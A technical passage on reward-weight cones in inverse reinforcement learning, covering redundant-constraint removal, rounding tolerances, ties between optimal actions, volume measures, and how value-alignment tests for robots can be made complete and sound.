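Kenneth Clarkson published a better approach in 1994. Avis and Jordan describe it for points, and it works for inequalities in the same way. The idea is to test each row only against rows that are already known to be essential. Let E be the list of these rows, which starts out empty, and let z be a point in the interior of the cone. For each row a that is not in E:

1. Solve the linear program for a with only the rows of E as the other constraints.
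2. If the value is 0, discard a. The rows of E imply it, so the full list does too.
3. If the value is −1, the solution w satisfies E but violates a. Move in a straight line from z towards w and find the first boundary on the way. Add the row of that boundary to E. If this row is not a, test a again.

The third step, which Fukuda calls ray shooting in *Polyhedral computation FAQ*, is necessary because a row outside E might still imply a. The line from z to w has to leave the cone before it reaches w, and the first row whose boundary it crosses is essential, provided it crosses only one boundary at that point. That row cannot be in E, because z and w both satisfy every row in E. Finding the crossing takes two dot products per row and no linear program.

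The four directions of the grid illustrate the method, with z = (−1, −4). E is empty when the method tests the first row, (0.1, −1), so the program can return w = (0, 1). The line from z to w crosses the boundary of (2.539, −1) first, 59 percent of the way along, then those of (1, −1) at 75 percent and (0.1, −1) at 80 percent. The method therefore adds (2.539, −1) to E. When it tests (0.1, −1) again, the program can return w = (1, 1.1). The line then crosses the boundary of (−1, 0) first, halfway along, so the method adds (−1, 0) to E. E now contains both essential rows, so the next test discards (0.1, −1) and one more discards (1, −1). The method solves four programs in total, each with at most two rows from E.

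Every program either discards a row or adds one to E, so m rows still need at most m programs. But if only s rows are essential, no program has more than s constraints besides the bound. Fukuda and Szedlák (2016), in *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality*, call this the fastest known method for finding all redundant constraints. They also give a faster variant for systems with at most two variables per inequality. Reward inequalities have this form only if every choice trades off at most two features.

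Avis and Jordan timed the simple pass in their own software, lrslib, against an implementation of Clarkson's method in Fukuda's cddlib. The times are in seconds:

| Input | Essential | Simple pass | Simple pass, 160 cores | Clarkson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,447 inequalities, dimension 21 | 3,444 | 203 | 3 | 165 |
| 40,000 inequalities, dimension 6 | 3,551 | 8,515 | 289 | 729 |
| 40,000 inequalities, dimension 6 | 261 | 2,814 | 145 | 83 |
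| 9,075 points, dimension 35 | 36 | 9,518 | 203 | 194 |

Clarkson's method and the simple method took about the same time on one processor when almost every inequality was essential. When only 261 of 40,000 inequalities were essential, Clarkson's method was 34 times as fast, and it was also faster than the simple method on 160 cores. Cones of reward weights should resemble this second case, since large environments produce many inequalities in few weights. But Clarkson's method was slower on a system of 20,029 inequalities produced by eliminating a variable, even though only 949 were essential. It took 455 seconds, and the simple method took 237.

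Avis and Jordan also found a gap in the original description. If the line crosses several boundaries at once, the method may add a redundant row to E. This can easily happen with a cone, because all its boundaries meet at zero. Had the first program in the grid returned a multiple of (1, 4), the line from (−1, −4) would have passed through zero and crossed all four boundaries at once. The method could then have kept the redundant row (1, −1). Avis and Jordan suggest a further search among the tied rows. Choosing z at random inside the cone is simpler and makes such ties very unlikely, but it requires a cone with volume.

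Clarkson's method is also used in machine learning. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) tunes the parameters of algorithms by dividing the parameter space into cells with flat sides. Its version of the method also returns a point in the neighboring cell for each side it finds. On the grid, this version would return weights in the wedge where the agent takes the shortcut, along with the inequality that separates this wedge from the detour's.

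### Rounding errors and tolerances

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so two rows that should be equal may differ slightly. A program therefore needs tolerances to decide when a row is zero, when two rows are equal, and when the value of a linear program counts as zero.

The test for zero rows is the most delicate, because the next step scales every surviving row to length 1. Suppose the grid's terminal cell gives its reward forever, so that every white path has a white count of 10. The comparisons between white paths should all be zero, and the cone should be w1 ≤ w0. If rounding leaves the count of state 4 at 9.999999999999998, comparing "left" with a bump in state 5 gives a tiny negative number for white, and comparing it with a bump in state 4 gives a tiny positive one. After scaling, these rows become (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which together require w0 = 0 and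 reduce the cone from a half-plane to a single ray.

A tolerance that is too loose deletes real rows. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bump 100 moves from the exit has a normal of length 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the program treats everything below 0.0001 as zero, it deletes this row. This is harmless if a cell closer to the exit gives the same direction, but a feature that matters only in distant states could lose its only constraint. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ would avoid both problems in this grid, because it is far above the rounding error but still keeps the row for a bump 200 moves away.

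When removing duplicates, a tolerance that is too tight leaves extra rows in the list but does not change the cone. A tolerance that is too loose can remove an inequality and keep a weaker one. Suppose state 2 offers both the reliable shortcut, which requires w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, and the slippery version that works eight times in ten, which requires w1 ≤ 2.375·w0. Rounded to one decimal, both unit normals are (0.9, −0.4). If the program keeps only the second inequality, the weights (−1, −2.45) pass, although the reliable shortcut is better than the detour by 0.08 under these weights.

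The linear program tolerates more rounding error because its value in exact arithmetic is either 0 or −1, so any cutoff well between the two works, such as −0.5. A program that bounds the weights instead of a_i·w loses this advantage. For example, the row w1 ≤ 2.54·w0 is slightly stricter than w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 when w0 is negative, so it is essential if both are in the list. With a_i·w bounded below by −1, the program's value is −1, reached at weights such as (−1000, −2539). With the weights bounded between −1 and 1, the value is only −0.0004, and a tolerance of 0.001 would delete the row.

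Deleting such rows may be a sensible choice. For example, suppose a cone with three weights has a regular polygon with 100 sides as its cross-section. All 100 rows are essential, but dropping every other one increases the area by only 0.1 percent. For teaching, a list half as long may be worth this error. For a safety test, it is better to keep all the rows, since the weights admitted by dropping them do not explain the policy.

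With exact arithmetic, the program can find duplicate rows without a tolerance. When the discount factor is 9/10 and moves always succeed, all the grid's counts are fractions, so the program can multiply each row by a common denominator to get whole numbers. Scaling to length 1 would introduce square roots, so Avis and Jordan instead divide each row by its greatest common divisor, which makes duplicates identical. The bump with normal (−0.6561, 0) becomes (−6561, 0) and then (−1, 0), while the shortcut's row becomes (2539, −1000).

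lrslib uses only exact arithmetic, and *Excursions in Polyhedral Computation using lrs* (Avis, 2025) provides examples that run in a browser. cddlib offers both exact and floating-point arithmetic, and its redundancy check lists duplicates, redundant rows and rows that are really equations. Fukuda warns that the floating-point version is much faster but may give a wrong answer. Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors during the calculation, but it doesn't correct errors in estimated feature counts.

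### How much removal saves in teaching

In the six-cell grid, a teacher who had to cover all four directions would need three state-action pairs, one each from states 1, 2 and 4. Once the redundant rows are removed, the teacher needs only the pair from state 2, which supplies both remaining directions, (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1).

To measure this effect, Brown and Niekum also ran their teaching algorithm on the 20 random 81-cell grids without removing redundant rows, and tried pairs drawn at random from the optimal policy:

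| Demonstrations | State-action pairs | Time | Policy loss | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant rows kept | 66.74 | 12.4 s | 0.001 | 0.62% |
| Redundant rows removed | 17.16 | 0.97 s | 0.001 | 0.67% |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | – | 0.015 | 10.1% |

Policy loss is how much less return the learner's policy earns than the teacher's, measured with the teacher's weights. Removing redundant rows cut the number of pairs by 74 percent without increasing this loss. The algorithm was also about 13 times as fast, even though it had to solve the linear programs first, because it had far fewer rows to cover. A short list is not enough by itself, since the learner made 15 times as many mistakes when given about as many random pairs.

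Each pair the algorithm picks covers at least one new essential row and, because there are four actions, at most three. It picked an average of 17.16 pairs per grid, so the average grid had between 17 and 52 essential rows out of a possible 243.

The difference in wrong actions is 0.05 percentage points, or about one cell across all 20 grids. Brown and Niekum attribute it to randomness in the learner's sampling, which is plausible for a gap this small. Still, the extra pairs could have helped a little, because the learner saw isolated pairs and did not know the teacher's later moves. In the six-cell grid, for example, such a learner cannot rule out the weights (1, −4) from "down" in state 2 alone, but it can from the redundant pair "left" in state 1.

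## Ties between optimal actions and cones without volume

Under the weights (−1, −4), the agent in the grid has exactly one best move in every state. Other weights can make two moves equally good, and an optimal agent may then make either. The feature counts of the two moves determine what an observer learns from such a tie.

### Equal counts and different counts

Under the weights (−1, −0.5), grey is less bad than white, and the best routes out from state 5 are now 5→4→1→0 and 5→2→1→0. Both cross white, white, grey and white cells in that order, so both have the counts (2.629, 0.81). The difference between the counts is zero, so the inequality is 0 ≥ 0, which holds for all weights. An observer who sees the agent take both routes therefore learns no more about the two colors than one who sees only one of them. The routes also stay tied under small changes to the weights. For example, both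 are still optimal under (−1, −0.6).

Now take the weights (−1, −2.539), under which the detour and the shortcut from state 2 have the same return. Their counts differ, so almost any change to the weights breaks the tie. If the agent takes the detour on one trip and the shortcut on another, the observer gets two opposite inequalities:

2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0 and w1 − 2.539·w0 ≥ 0

Together, the inequalities require w1 = 2.539·w0. This equation gives the exact rate at which the agent trades grey cells against white ones, whereas an inequality would only limit that rate.

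### Which of the tied actions the teacher shows

Suppose a teacher has the weights (−1, −2.539). If the teacher always goes down from state 2, the observer gets the detour's cone, a wedge of 21.5 degrees. If the teacher always goes left from there, the observer gets the shortcut's cone, a wedge of 23.5 degrees. The true weights lie on the boundary between the two wedges, so both cones are correct, but neither includes the equation that would restrict the weights to that boundary.

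The behavioral equivalence class of the policy that always goes down is the whole wedge, because that policy is optimal throughout it. But Brown and Niekum's theorem includes inequalities for every action with the highest optimal action value, even if the policy never takes it, which leaves only the equation's ray. They avoid this conflict by assuming, as Cakmak and Lopes do, that a stochastic optimal policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions. The teacher's policy then uses both routes, so its class is the ray.

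The cone doesn't depend on the exact probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions. A policy that takes the shortcut once in a hundred trips is optimal only if both routes are optimal. The probabilities become useful when an observer has seen only a few trips. If two actions are optimal and equally likely, the chance that the agent goes down ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so ten such trips are good evidence that going down is strictly better. This inference would be wrong if the agent went down out of habit.

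The assumption also affects the teaching algorithm, which samples paths from each starting cell and searches them for the inequalities it needs. If it samples five paths from state 2, all five take the same route with probability 1/16. The algorithm then still needs the inequality from the other route, but none of the samples contain it, so the loop, as Brown and Niekum write it, never ends. Their proof of termination assumes that the teacher can eventually show every optimal state-action pair. Listing these pairs directly instead of sampling paths avoids the problem.

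Larian and colleagues draw every tied optimal action in their 200 small grids. To compute the cones, they describe pairing each optimal action with the non-optimal ones. If a program takes this literally, it never compares two tied actions with each other. At the weights (−1, −2.539), with counts from the detour policy, it would require both "down" and "left" to beat a bump in state 2, which leaves

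3.1951·w0 ≤ w1 ≤ w0

This wedge is 27.6 degrees wide. It contains (−1, −3), which makes the shortcut suboptimal, and (−1, −2), which makes the detour suboptimal. The program has to compare the routes directly to find the weights that make both optimal.

A program that detects ties also needs a tolerance. If it misses a tie, the cone is too large but still contains the true weights. Reporting a false tie is worse because it can exclude them. For example, under the true weights (−1, −2.54), the detour is better than the shortcut by 0.0009. A program with a tolerance of 0.001 would treat the two as tied and impose the equation w1 = 2.539·w0, which the true weights don't satisfy.

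### The lost dimension

In the grid, the weights that satisfy the equation form a line, and the condition w0 ≤ 0 from the other states reduces it to the ray through (−1, −2.539). The observer now knows the weights up to a positive scale factor, which behavior cannot determine.

With more weights, one equation leaves much more open. Suppose an agent passes through four rooms, in each of which it can take the contents of a box or leave them. The boxes contain blue, gold and red tokens with weights x, y and z. Its choice in one room doesn't affect the next, so each normal is just the difference between taking and leaving. For a teacher with the weights (0, 1, −1), the choices are:

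| Room | Box | Teacher's choice | Normals | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one blue | either | (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) | x = 0 |
| 2 | one gold | takes it | (0, 1, 0) | y ≥ 0 |
| 3 | five blue, one gold | takes them | (5, 1, 0) | 5x + y ≥ 0 |
| 4 | one red | leaves it | (0, 0, −1) | z ≤ 0 |

After seeing both choices in room 1, the observer knows only that x is zero. The remaining weights fill a plane. They include (0, −1, 1), under which the agent would leave the gold and take the red. Adding rooms 2 and 4 leaves a quarter of the plane, which still has no volume.

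Each equation that does not follow from the others lowers the dimension of the cone by one. With k weights, k − 1 such equations reduce the cone to a line. One tie is therefore enough in the grid, but with eight features, seven such equations are needed.

### Volume as a measure of what is unknown

Cakmak and Lopes measure uncertainty by the volume of the remaining weights, and the result depends on the shape of the region they sample from. The grid's cone fills 4.9 percent of the square from −1 to 1 but 6.0 percent of the disk of radius 1, because the square has extra area in its corners and the cone lies near an axis. A wedge of 20 degrees around a diagonal fills 5.6 percent of the disk and 7.5 percent of the square. The wedge is therefore smaller than the grid's cone in the disk but larger in the square, so a teacher who wants to leave as little volume as possible could choose different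 demonstrations depending on the shape.

Larian and colleagues use the disk, or a ball if there are more than two weights. Lee and colleagues measure area on the surface of the unit sphere, which also excludes the zero reward. They rate a demonstration by the ratio of the areas before and after it. A cone takes up the same share of the sphere's surface as it does of the ball, so the two measures agree.

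The units of the features affect the cone's share of volume more than the shape does. If the observer codes the grey cell as 10 instead of 1, the grey weight has to be a tenth as large to give the same reward, and the cone becomes w1 ≤ 0.2539·w0 with w0 ≤ 0. Its share of the square rises from 4.9 to 21.8 percent, although the policy and the evidence are the same. A share of volume is therefore useful for comparing demonstrations within one set-up, but it has little meaning as a measure of how much one knows about an agent's reward.

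### When the volume is zero

A plane has no volume in three dimensions. In the example with the rooms, the volume therefore drops to zero after both choices in room 1 are shown, even though the weights of gold and red tokens are still completely unknown. Once a teacher that minimizes volume has shown one choice in room 1, it shows the other, because no other demonstration can leave a smaller volume. It then stops without entering the other rooms.

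Brown and Niekum give an example of this in their appendix. On a small grid with red and grey cells, the volume method selects demonstrations that include two optimal actions from the same state. It then measures no remaining uncertainty and stops. But the demonstrations don't show how the rewards of red and grey cells compare, and none of them starts in the upper right cell, so the learner can't tell what to do there.

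They conclude that the volume falls to zero whenever the teacher shows two optimal actions from the same state. This is true only if the feature counts differ. The two routes from state 5 under (−1, −0.5) have equal counts, so their constraint is 0 = 0 and removes no weights from the cone. But rounding can turn equal counts into two opposite normals, and the estimated volume then also falls to zero.

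Flat sets also undermine the proof by Larian and colleagues that unlimited comparisons leave strictly less volume than demonstrations do, because a flat set already has zero volume.

### Volume against half-spaces

Brown and Niekum tested how much the volume method loses in practice by running it with different numbers of sampled weight vectors on their 20 random 81-cell grids. They stopped each run when no further state-action pair lowered the estimated volume.

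| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 s |
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Covering the half-spaces | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 0.97 s |

The last tenfold increase in samples added 1.8 pairs. At that rate, the volume method would need almost five more tenfold increases, and years of computing, to select as many pairs as the other algorithm.

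Ties can't fully explain why the runs ended. If they did, more samples would have made little difference, because a flat set contains practically none of the samples, however many the program draws. More generally, a cone in eight dimensions can be too narrow for the samples to hit. Suppose the demonstrations have revealed the sign of each of the eight weights and the order of their sizes. Only one in 256 × 40,320 weight vectors from the box fits, or about one in 10.3 million, so even the largest sample would contain only one such vector on average. The estimate then can't distinguish between further demonstrations, even though an agent's detours depend on how much larger one penalty is than another, not just on their order.

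A second experiment supports this explanation. Brown and Niekum used 36-cell grids, six-step demonstrations, and a teacher who always takes the same action in a given state, so ties could not flatten the cone. Even with a million samples, the volume method selected too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features. As the number of features grew, the number of demonstrations it selected levelled off and even fell slightly, while the covering algorithm selected more.

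Neither experiment compares the two methods at the same number of demonstrations. The volume method may choose its first eight pairs well but stop too early. Cakmak and Lopes originally had the method stop at a threshold that the user sets, but the right threshold differs between environments. If it is too low, the method never stops, and if it is too high, the learner gets too few examples.

Better sampling helps only partly. Computing the volume exactly belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast method. Hit-and-run sampling, which moves a point through the set in random directions, handles many dimensions better, but Brown and Niekum point out that it needs a set with an interior. A teacher could also show only one of the tied actions. This is enough to teach good behavior, but it loses the equation that the tie provides, which is the teacher's most precise evidence.

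### Minimal lists that differ

The linear-programming test for redundant inequalities still works on a flat cone, but its result depends on the order of the rows. In the plane x = 0, the conditions y ≥ 0 and 5x + y ≥ 0 are the same, so the normals (0, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) cut the plane in the same place. Each is redundant if the other is present:

(0, 1, 0) = (5, 1, 0) + 5·(−1, 0, 0)

(5, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0) + 5·(1, 0, 0)

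The program deletes whichever of the rows (0, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) it tests first and keeps the other. Either resulting list describes the cone correctly.

Even the length of the list can vary. Suppose actions a, b and c tie in one state and the teacher shows all three. The program could keep a ≥ b, b ≥ c and c ≥ a, where each letter stands for the action's value. These three inequalities force the values to be equal. The program could instead keep a ≥ b, b ≥ a, a ≥ c and c ≥ a, which force the same equality. None of these four can be dropped, even though the first list needs only three.

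This matters because Brown and Niekum's algorithm checks coverage by matching normals. It computes the minimal list for the whole policy, then crosses off each normal that appears among a demonstration's normals. This works for a cone with volume, because its minimal list is unique. But suppose the list contains (5, 1, 0), one demonstration passes through rooms 2 and 4, and another passes through room 3. The two choices in room 1 and the first demonstration already determine the cone, but (5, 1, 0) is not among their normals. The algorithm therefore adds the second demonstration, which is unnecessary but doesn't mislead the learner.

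The same mismatch can distort the result of Brown and Niekum's Bayesian learner, which also evaluates how well chosen a demonstration is. To compare two lists, the learner pairs up the normals and scores each pair by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between them, so identical directions score 1. The normals (0, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) cut the plane in the same place, but they are 78.7 degrees apart and score only 0.56. If the other three of the four normals match perfectly, the average falls to 0.89. With the setting Brown and Niekum used for sorting balls, this gap multiplies the probability of the reward by about 0.00002, which almost rules out the reward even though both lists are correct. This can happen only for candidate rewards with exact ties.

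### Finding the equations first

To get a unique list, one can separate the equations from the inequalities before removing redundant rows. For a cone with normals a₁, …, a_n, a single linear program finds all the equations:

maximize t₁ + … + t_n subject to a_i·w ≥ t_i and 0 ≤ t_i ≤ 1 for every i

If some w in the cone makes a_i·w positive, we can scale it until a_i·w is at least 1. If we add up one such vector for each row that has one, the sum w satisfies a_i·w ≥ 1 for all of these rows. At the optimum, t_i is therefore 1 for every true inequality and 0 for every row that holds with equality throughout the cone. In the example with the rooms, the program can return w = (0, 1, −1), with t = 0 for the two rows from room 1 and t = 1 for the other three.

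The next step removes from every other normal the part that the equations make irrelevant. With one equation e·w = 0, the new normal is

a′ = a − ((a·e)/(e·e))·e

With several equations, one subtracts from each inequality's normal its projection onto the span of the equations' normals. For e = (1, 0, 0), the normal (5, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), a duplicate that the program can drop. After this projection, the usual redundancy tests give a list that is unique up to positive factors. In the grid with the weights (−1, −2.539), only one dimension remains, so the normals of all the worse actions project onto the same direction, (−1, −2.539), and the cone needs one equation and one inequality.

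When matching demonstrations to this list, the teacher must also cover the equations. The normals (0, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) are interchangeable only for a learner who already knows that x = 0. For a learner who has seen only rooms 2 and 3, the weights (−1, 1, 0) satisfy the first condition but violate the second. A program can check this by finding the equations that the selected demonstrations imply and testing whether they span the same space as the full cone's equations.

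The same projection makes the volume measure usable again. Within the plane x = 0, the program can compare areas, and hit-and-run sampling works because the cone has an interior there. But an area in a plane can't be compared with a volume in space, so the teacher should report both the cone's dimension and its size in that dimension.

### How common ties are

If the weights come from a continuous distribution, a tie between different feature counts has probability zero. Two different feature-count vectors x and x′ tie when (x − x′)·r = 0, and the rewards r that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves this for any absolutely continuous distribution of rewards. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the best vector is almost always unique.

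More than one policy can produce the same unique best vector. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states the result for visit distributions (the discounted numbers of visits to each state) and treats two actions as equivalent if they lead to the same states with the same probabilities. In the grid, moving up and moving right in state 2 are equivalent because the agent hits a wall and stays in state 2 either way. If state 2 has the highest reward, staying there is optimal, so both actions are optimal.

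In both results, each state has its own reward. When states share features, ties between equal counts become much more common, because two cells of the same color have the same features for the observer. In the two-color grid, the weights with exactly one optimal deterministic policy fill only 45 of the 360 degrees. In the rest of the plane, several policies are optimal, but the ties between them don't reduce the cone's volume. Ties between different counts occur only at zero and on the six rays that separate the wedges.

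One can also fix the reward and draw the environment at random. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, do this with a uniform distribution over all transition probabilities. They prove that, for any reward that isn't the same in every state, almost every environment has exactly one optimal deterministic policy, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. In the grid, by contrast, random rewards favor some policies over others. The theorem doesn't apply to the grid. In a random environment, every action has some chance of leading to every state, but moves in the grid always succeed, so their transition probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Such environments belong to the set of volume zero that the theorem leaves out.

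People who design tasks also choose their numbers deliberately. Of the four navigation tasks that Cakmak and Lopes used, one gives two kinds of terrain the same penalty and another gives two goals the same reward. In the terrain task, their algorithm starts its only demonstration at the farthest cell from which both ways around are equally long. The six-cell grid has such a tie under the weights (−1, −1), which describe an agent that wants to leave quickly. From state 4, the agent can go through state 3 or through the grey cell. If it takes each route at least once, the observer learns that w0 = w1.

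## The zero reward and other weights on the boundary

The zero reward lies in every policy's cone, since a·0 = 0 satisfies the inequality for any normal a. But an agent that always gets zero has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Suppose the teacher in the grid has the weights (−1, −10) and starts in state 2, where the detour is worth −4.0951. A learner with the zero reward may take the detour too, or it may walk to the grey cell and stay there forever, which is worth −91 under the teacher's weights.

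A program that only looks for weights satisfying the inequalities can easily return zero. Kim and colleagues warn that this depends on the objective and on how the solver breaks ties. Zero is easy to exclude, for example by fixing the length of w at 1. Tiny weights are not a problem in themselves, since (−0.001, −0.01) has the same optimal policy as (−1, −10). The other boundary weights, which satisfy at least one non-trivial inequality with equality, are harder to handle.

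### Non-constant rewards that still fail

According to Proposition 1 of Brown and Niekum, a learner loses nothing by planning with any weights in the cone of the teacher's policy, as long as the reward is not the same in every state. They write that this follows directly from the definition of the cone. But the definition only guarantees that the teacher's policy is one of the best policies under the learner's weights. If there are others, the learner may choose one that the teacher considers bad:

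| Learner's weights | What the learner may do from state 2 | Value under (−1, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −10) | take the detour | −4.10 |
| (0, −1) | wander on white cells forever | −10 |
| (−1, −2.539) | take the shortcut through grey | −10.81 |

The weights (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539) lie in the cone, on its two extreme rays. Neither gives a constant reward, but other policies tie with the teacher's along each ray.

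A reward can differ between states and still make all policies equally good, like the earlier weights (1, 0.1, 0.1) for exit, white and grey. The proposition covers this reward because it isn't constant, but the reward is as uninformative as the zero reward.

The proposition still fails if the learner chooses among tied actions with equal probability, as Brown and Niekum assume. With (0, −1), the learner moves randomly among the white cells until it reaches the exit, and its expected return under the teacher's weights is −8.78. With (−1, −2.539), it takes each route from state 2 half the time, and its expected return is −7.45.

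The missing premise is that the learner's weights lie inside the cone, away from its boundary. Suppose w is such a vector and another policy is also optimal under w. Let d be the teacher's feature counts from some state minus the other policy's. Then w·d = 0, while v·d ≥ 0 for every v in the cone. If d were not zero, a small step from w in the direction −d would stay inside the cone but make the product with d negative, a contradiction. So d is zero, and the two policies have the same return under any weights, including the teacher's.

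The argument also works for a flat cone, if "inside" means inside relative to the line or plane that the cone spans. Then d may be nonzero, but it is perpendicular to the whole cone. The teacher's weights lie in the cone, so the rival still has the same return under them.

How often the gap matters depends on how the learner finds its weights. If the cone has volume, a learner that samples weights from a continuous distribution almost never picks a point exactly on the cone's boundary. This may be why the problem isn't noticeable in Brown and Niekum's experiments. A linear program, however, often returns a corner of the permitted region, which tends to be on that boundary.

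### Consistent rewards and aligned rewards

Two years later, Brown and colleagues separated two sets that the proposition had treated as one. The consistent reward set is the cone of a given policy. The aligned reward set starts from a human's reward R instead:

ARS(R) = { R′ : every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R }

A robot that acts optimally for a reward in this set also acts optimally for the human, however it breaks ties. To find such rewards, Brown and colleagues use stricter inequalities. Their Lemma 1 states that the robot's weights w′ are aligned if

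w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal under the human's reward, and every action b that is not. The counts μ come from an optimal policy of the human. For a human with the weights (−1, −10), the conditions in the grid reduce to w0 < 0 and w1 < 2.539·w0. This is the old cone without its boundary, so zero, (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539) all fail.

Brown and colleagues first argue that the human's policy is also optimal under the robot's reward, because every action the policy avoids is strictly worse. The policy's action values are then the highest possible under that reward. In every state, the actions the human considers wrong are therefore strictly worse than the best action, and a rational robot never takes them.

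The lemma's condition is sufficient for a reward to be aligned, and it is also necessary if the human has exactly one optimal action in each state. An aligned reward must then make the human's policy the only optimal one, which requires every inequality to be strict. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The expert's policy is uniquely optimal if every action the expert doesn't use is strictly worse. This also requires the expert to use only one action per state, because if an expert alternates between two equally good actions, always taking one of them is optimal too.

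### When the human has ties

The lemma compares optimal actions only with non-optimal ones, not with each other. This doesn't matter if the tied actions have equal feature counts. If the counts differ, the first step of the proof can fail, because the robot may strongly prefer one of two actions that the human considers equal. The human's policy then need not be optimal for the robot.

The earlier example with three weights shows how a misaligned robot can pass. In cell A, action a earns x and b leads to cell B, where c earns y and d earns z. Suppose the human's weights are (1, 0, 0). The human then takes a in A, and both actions are optimal in B. If the human's policy picks c in B, the lemma leaves only the condition x > γy. A robot with the weights (1, 0, 100) satisfies it, but goes to B and takes d for a reward of 100, which earns the human nothing.

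If the human's policy instead picks c and d with equal probability, the condition becomes x > γ(y + z)/2. This excludes (1, 0, 100) but allows (1, −100, 100), and a robot with that reward also goes to B and takes d.

Ties can also make aligned robots fail. Take a human in the grid with the weights (−1, −2.539), who considers the detour and the shortcut equally good. Robots that take either route are aligned, and the aligned weights are all those with w1 < w0 < 0. With the detour policy's counts, the lemma accepts only

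3.1951·w0 < w1 < w0

and so rejects (−1, −4), although a robot with these weights always takes the detour. With the shortcut policy's counts, the accepted range is 9.1·w0 < w1 < 1.81·w0, which includes (−1, −4) but not (−1, −1.5). The verdict therefore depends on which of the human's optimal policies the tester happens to use.

The tester can keep misaligned robots out by picking one optimal policy and adding a weak inequality (≥ 0) between its action and every action tied with it. In the example with A and B, this adds y ≥ z, which (1, 0, 100) fails. To accept every aligned robot, the tester repeats this for each of the human's deterministic optimal policies and passes any robot that satisfies at least one of the resulting lists. Several lists are necessary because the aligned rewards don't always form an intersection of half-spaces. For a human with the weights (0, 1, 1), the aligned rewards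 include (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1, 1).

### Tests for robots

If a robot can report its weights, the tester needs only one question to check them against the strict inequalities. Brown and colleagues also cover robots that reveal less:

| The robot reveals | Questions needed | In the six-cell grid |
|---|---|---|
| its weights | 1 | 1 |
| the reward of any state | at most one per feature | 2 |
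| the values of states and actions | at most d + 1 per feature, if an action can lead to d different states | 4 |
| which of two paths it prefers | depends on the cone | 2 |

In the grid, the two path questions could be whether the robot prefers the detour to the shortcut, and whether it prefers leaving from state 3 at once to bumping into the wall first. A robot with the zero reward has no preference either way. If the tester forces it to choose, it gets both answers right by chance one time in four, so the tester should allow "no preference" as an answer and count it as a failure.

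A question about two paths that an optimal agent would never take can make the test too strict. If the human's weights are (−1, −4), a robot with (−1, −10) would fail the earlier comparison between the shortcut and a detour after three bumps, even though it behaves exactly like the human in this grid. When Brown and colleagues generated path questions at random, almost no reward passed.

Testing is harder if the robot reveals only its actions. A robot that acts at random can give the right answer every time by luck, so no finite number of questions makes the tester certain. With four actions of which one is right, the chance of ten correct answers is about one in a million. Brown and colleagues therefore compared three shortcuts for choosing the states in which to ask:

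- States where the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold.
- States on the paths that Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm selects.
- States that supply the essential inequalities.

The experiments used 50 random grids for each combination of grid size and number of features, and tested misaligned agents with randomly drawn rewards. Asking for weights or path preferences caught every misaligned agent. Testing with the teaching paths missed only a few. Testing at the states with essential inequalities took fewer questions but missed more. With the threshold method, the number of questions grew with the size of the grid even when the number of features stayed the same. The results fit the theory, since one correct action in a state doesn't show that the robot's weights satisfy the inequality from that state.

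Another experiment used a driving simulator, where states and actions are continuous and the tester has to infer the human's reward from preferences between paths. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions the human had answered. Correctness here meant agreement with the human on a list drawn from more than 1,000 such questions, so the result measures how well a short questionnaire predicts a long one. In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72 percent. The researchers labeled a reward as aligned if one path it produced looked reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified.

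Brown and colleagues also describe a test that covers all environments with the same states and rewards. The tester builds two environments in which the robot can stay in a state forever or take a gamble that leads to the human's best state with some probability and otherwise to the human's worst. Suppose a state's reward is 0.7 on a scale where the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. The robot should stay in the environment where the gamble succeeds with probability 0.65 and gamble in the one where it succeeds with probability 0.75. If the robot answers correctly in every state, its rewards are within 0.05 of the human's on this scale. At a discount factor of 0.9, it can then lose at most 1 in discounted return in any of the environments the test covers.

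The zero reward also passes this test. A robot with that reward is indifferent everywhere, so it may stay in one environment and gamble in the other. The proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for this robot. Constant rewards are the only exception, but the tester cannot exclude them from the robot's policy alone, because every policy is optimal under them. The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the robot's reward is not constant.

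### A vector well inside the cone

A learner that needs a single reward should choose one inside the cone, preferably not too close to the boundary. Under (−0.001, −1), the detour is the only optimal route from state 2, but its value is −0.0041 and the value of wandering forever is −0.01. A planner that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best might therefore wander, as it might if the weight on white cells were zero.

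We can find a vector far from the boundary with one more linear program. Let n₁, …, n_m be the normals, scaled to length 1:

maximize t subject to n_i·w ≥ t for every i, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every weight j

Because the normals have length 1, n_i·w is the distance from w to the boundary of half-space i. The program maximizes the smallest of these distances, t. The weights need limits because doubling w doubles t, so t could otherwise grow indefinitely.

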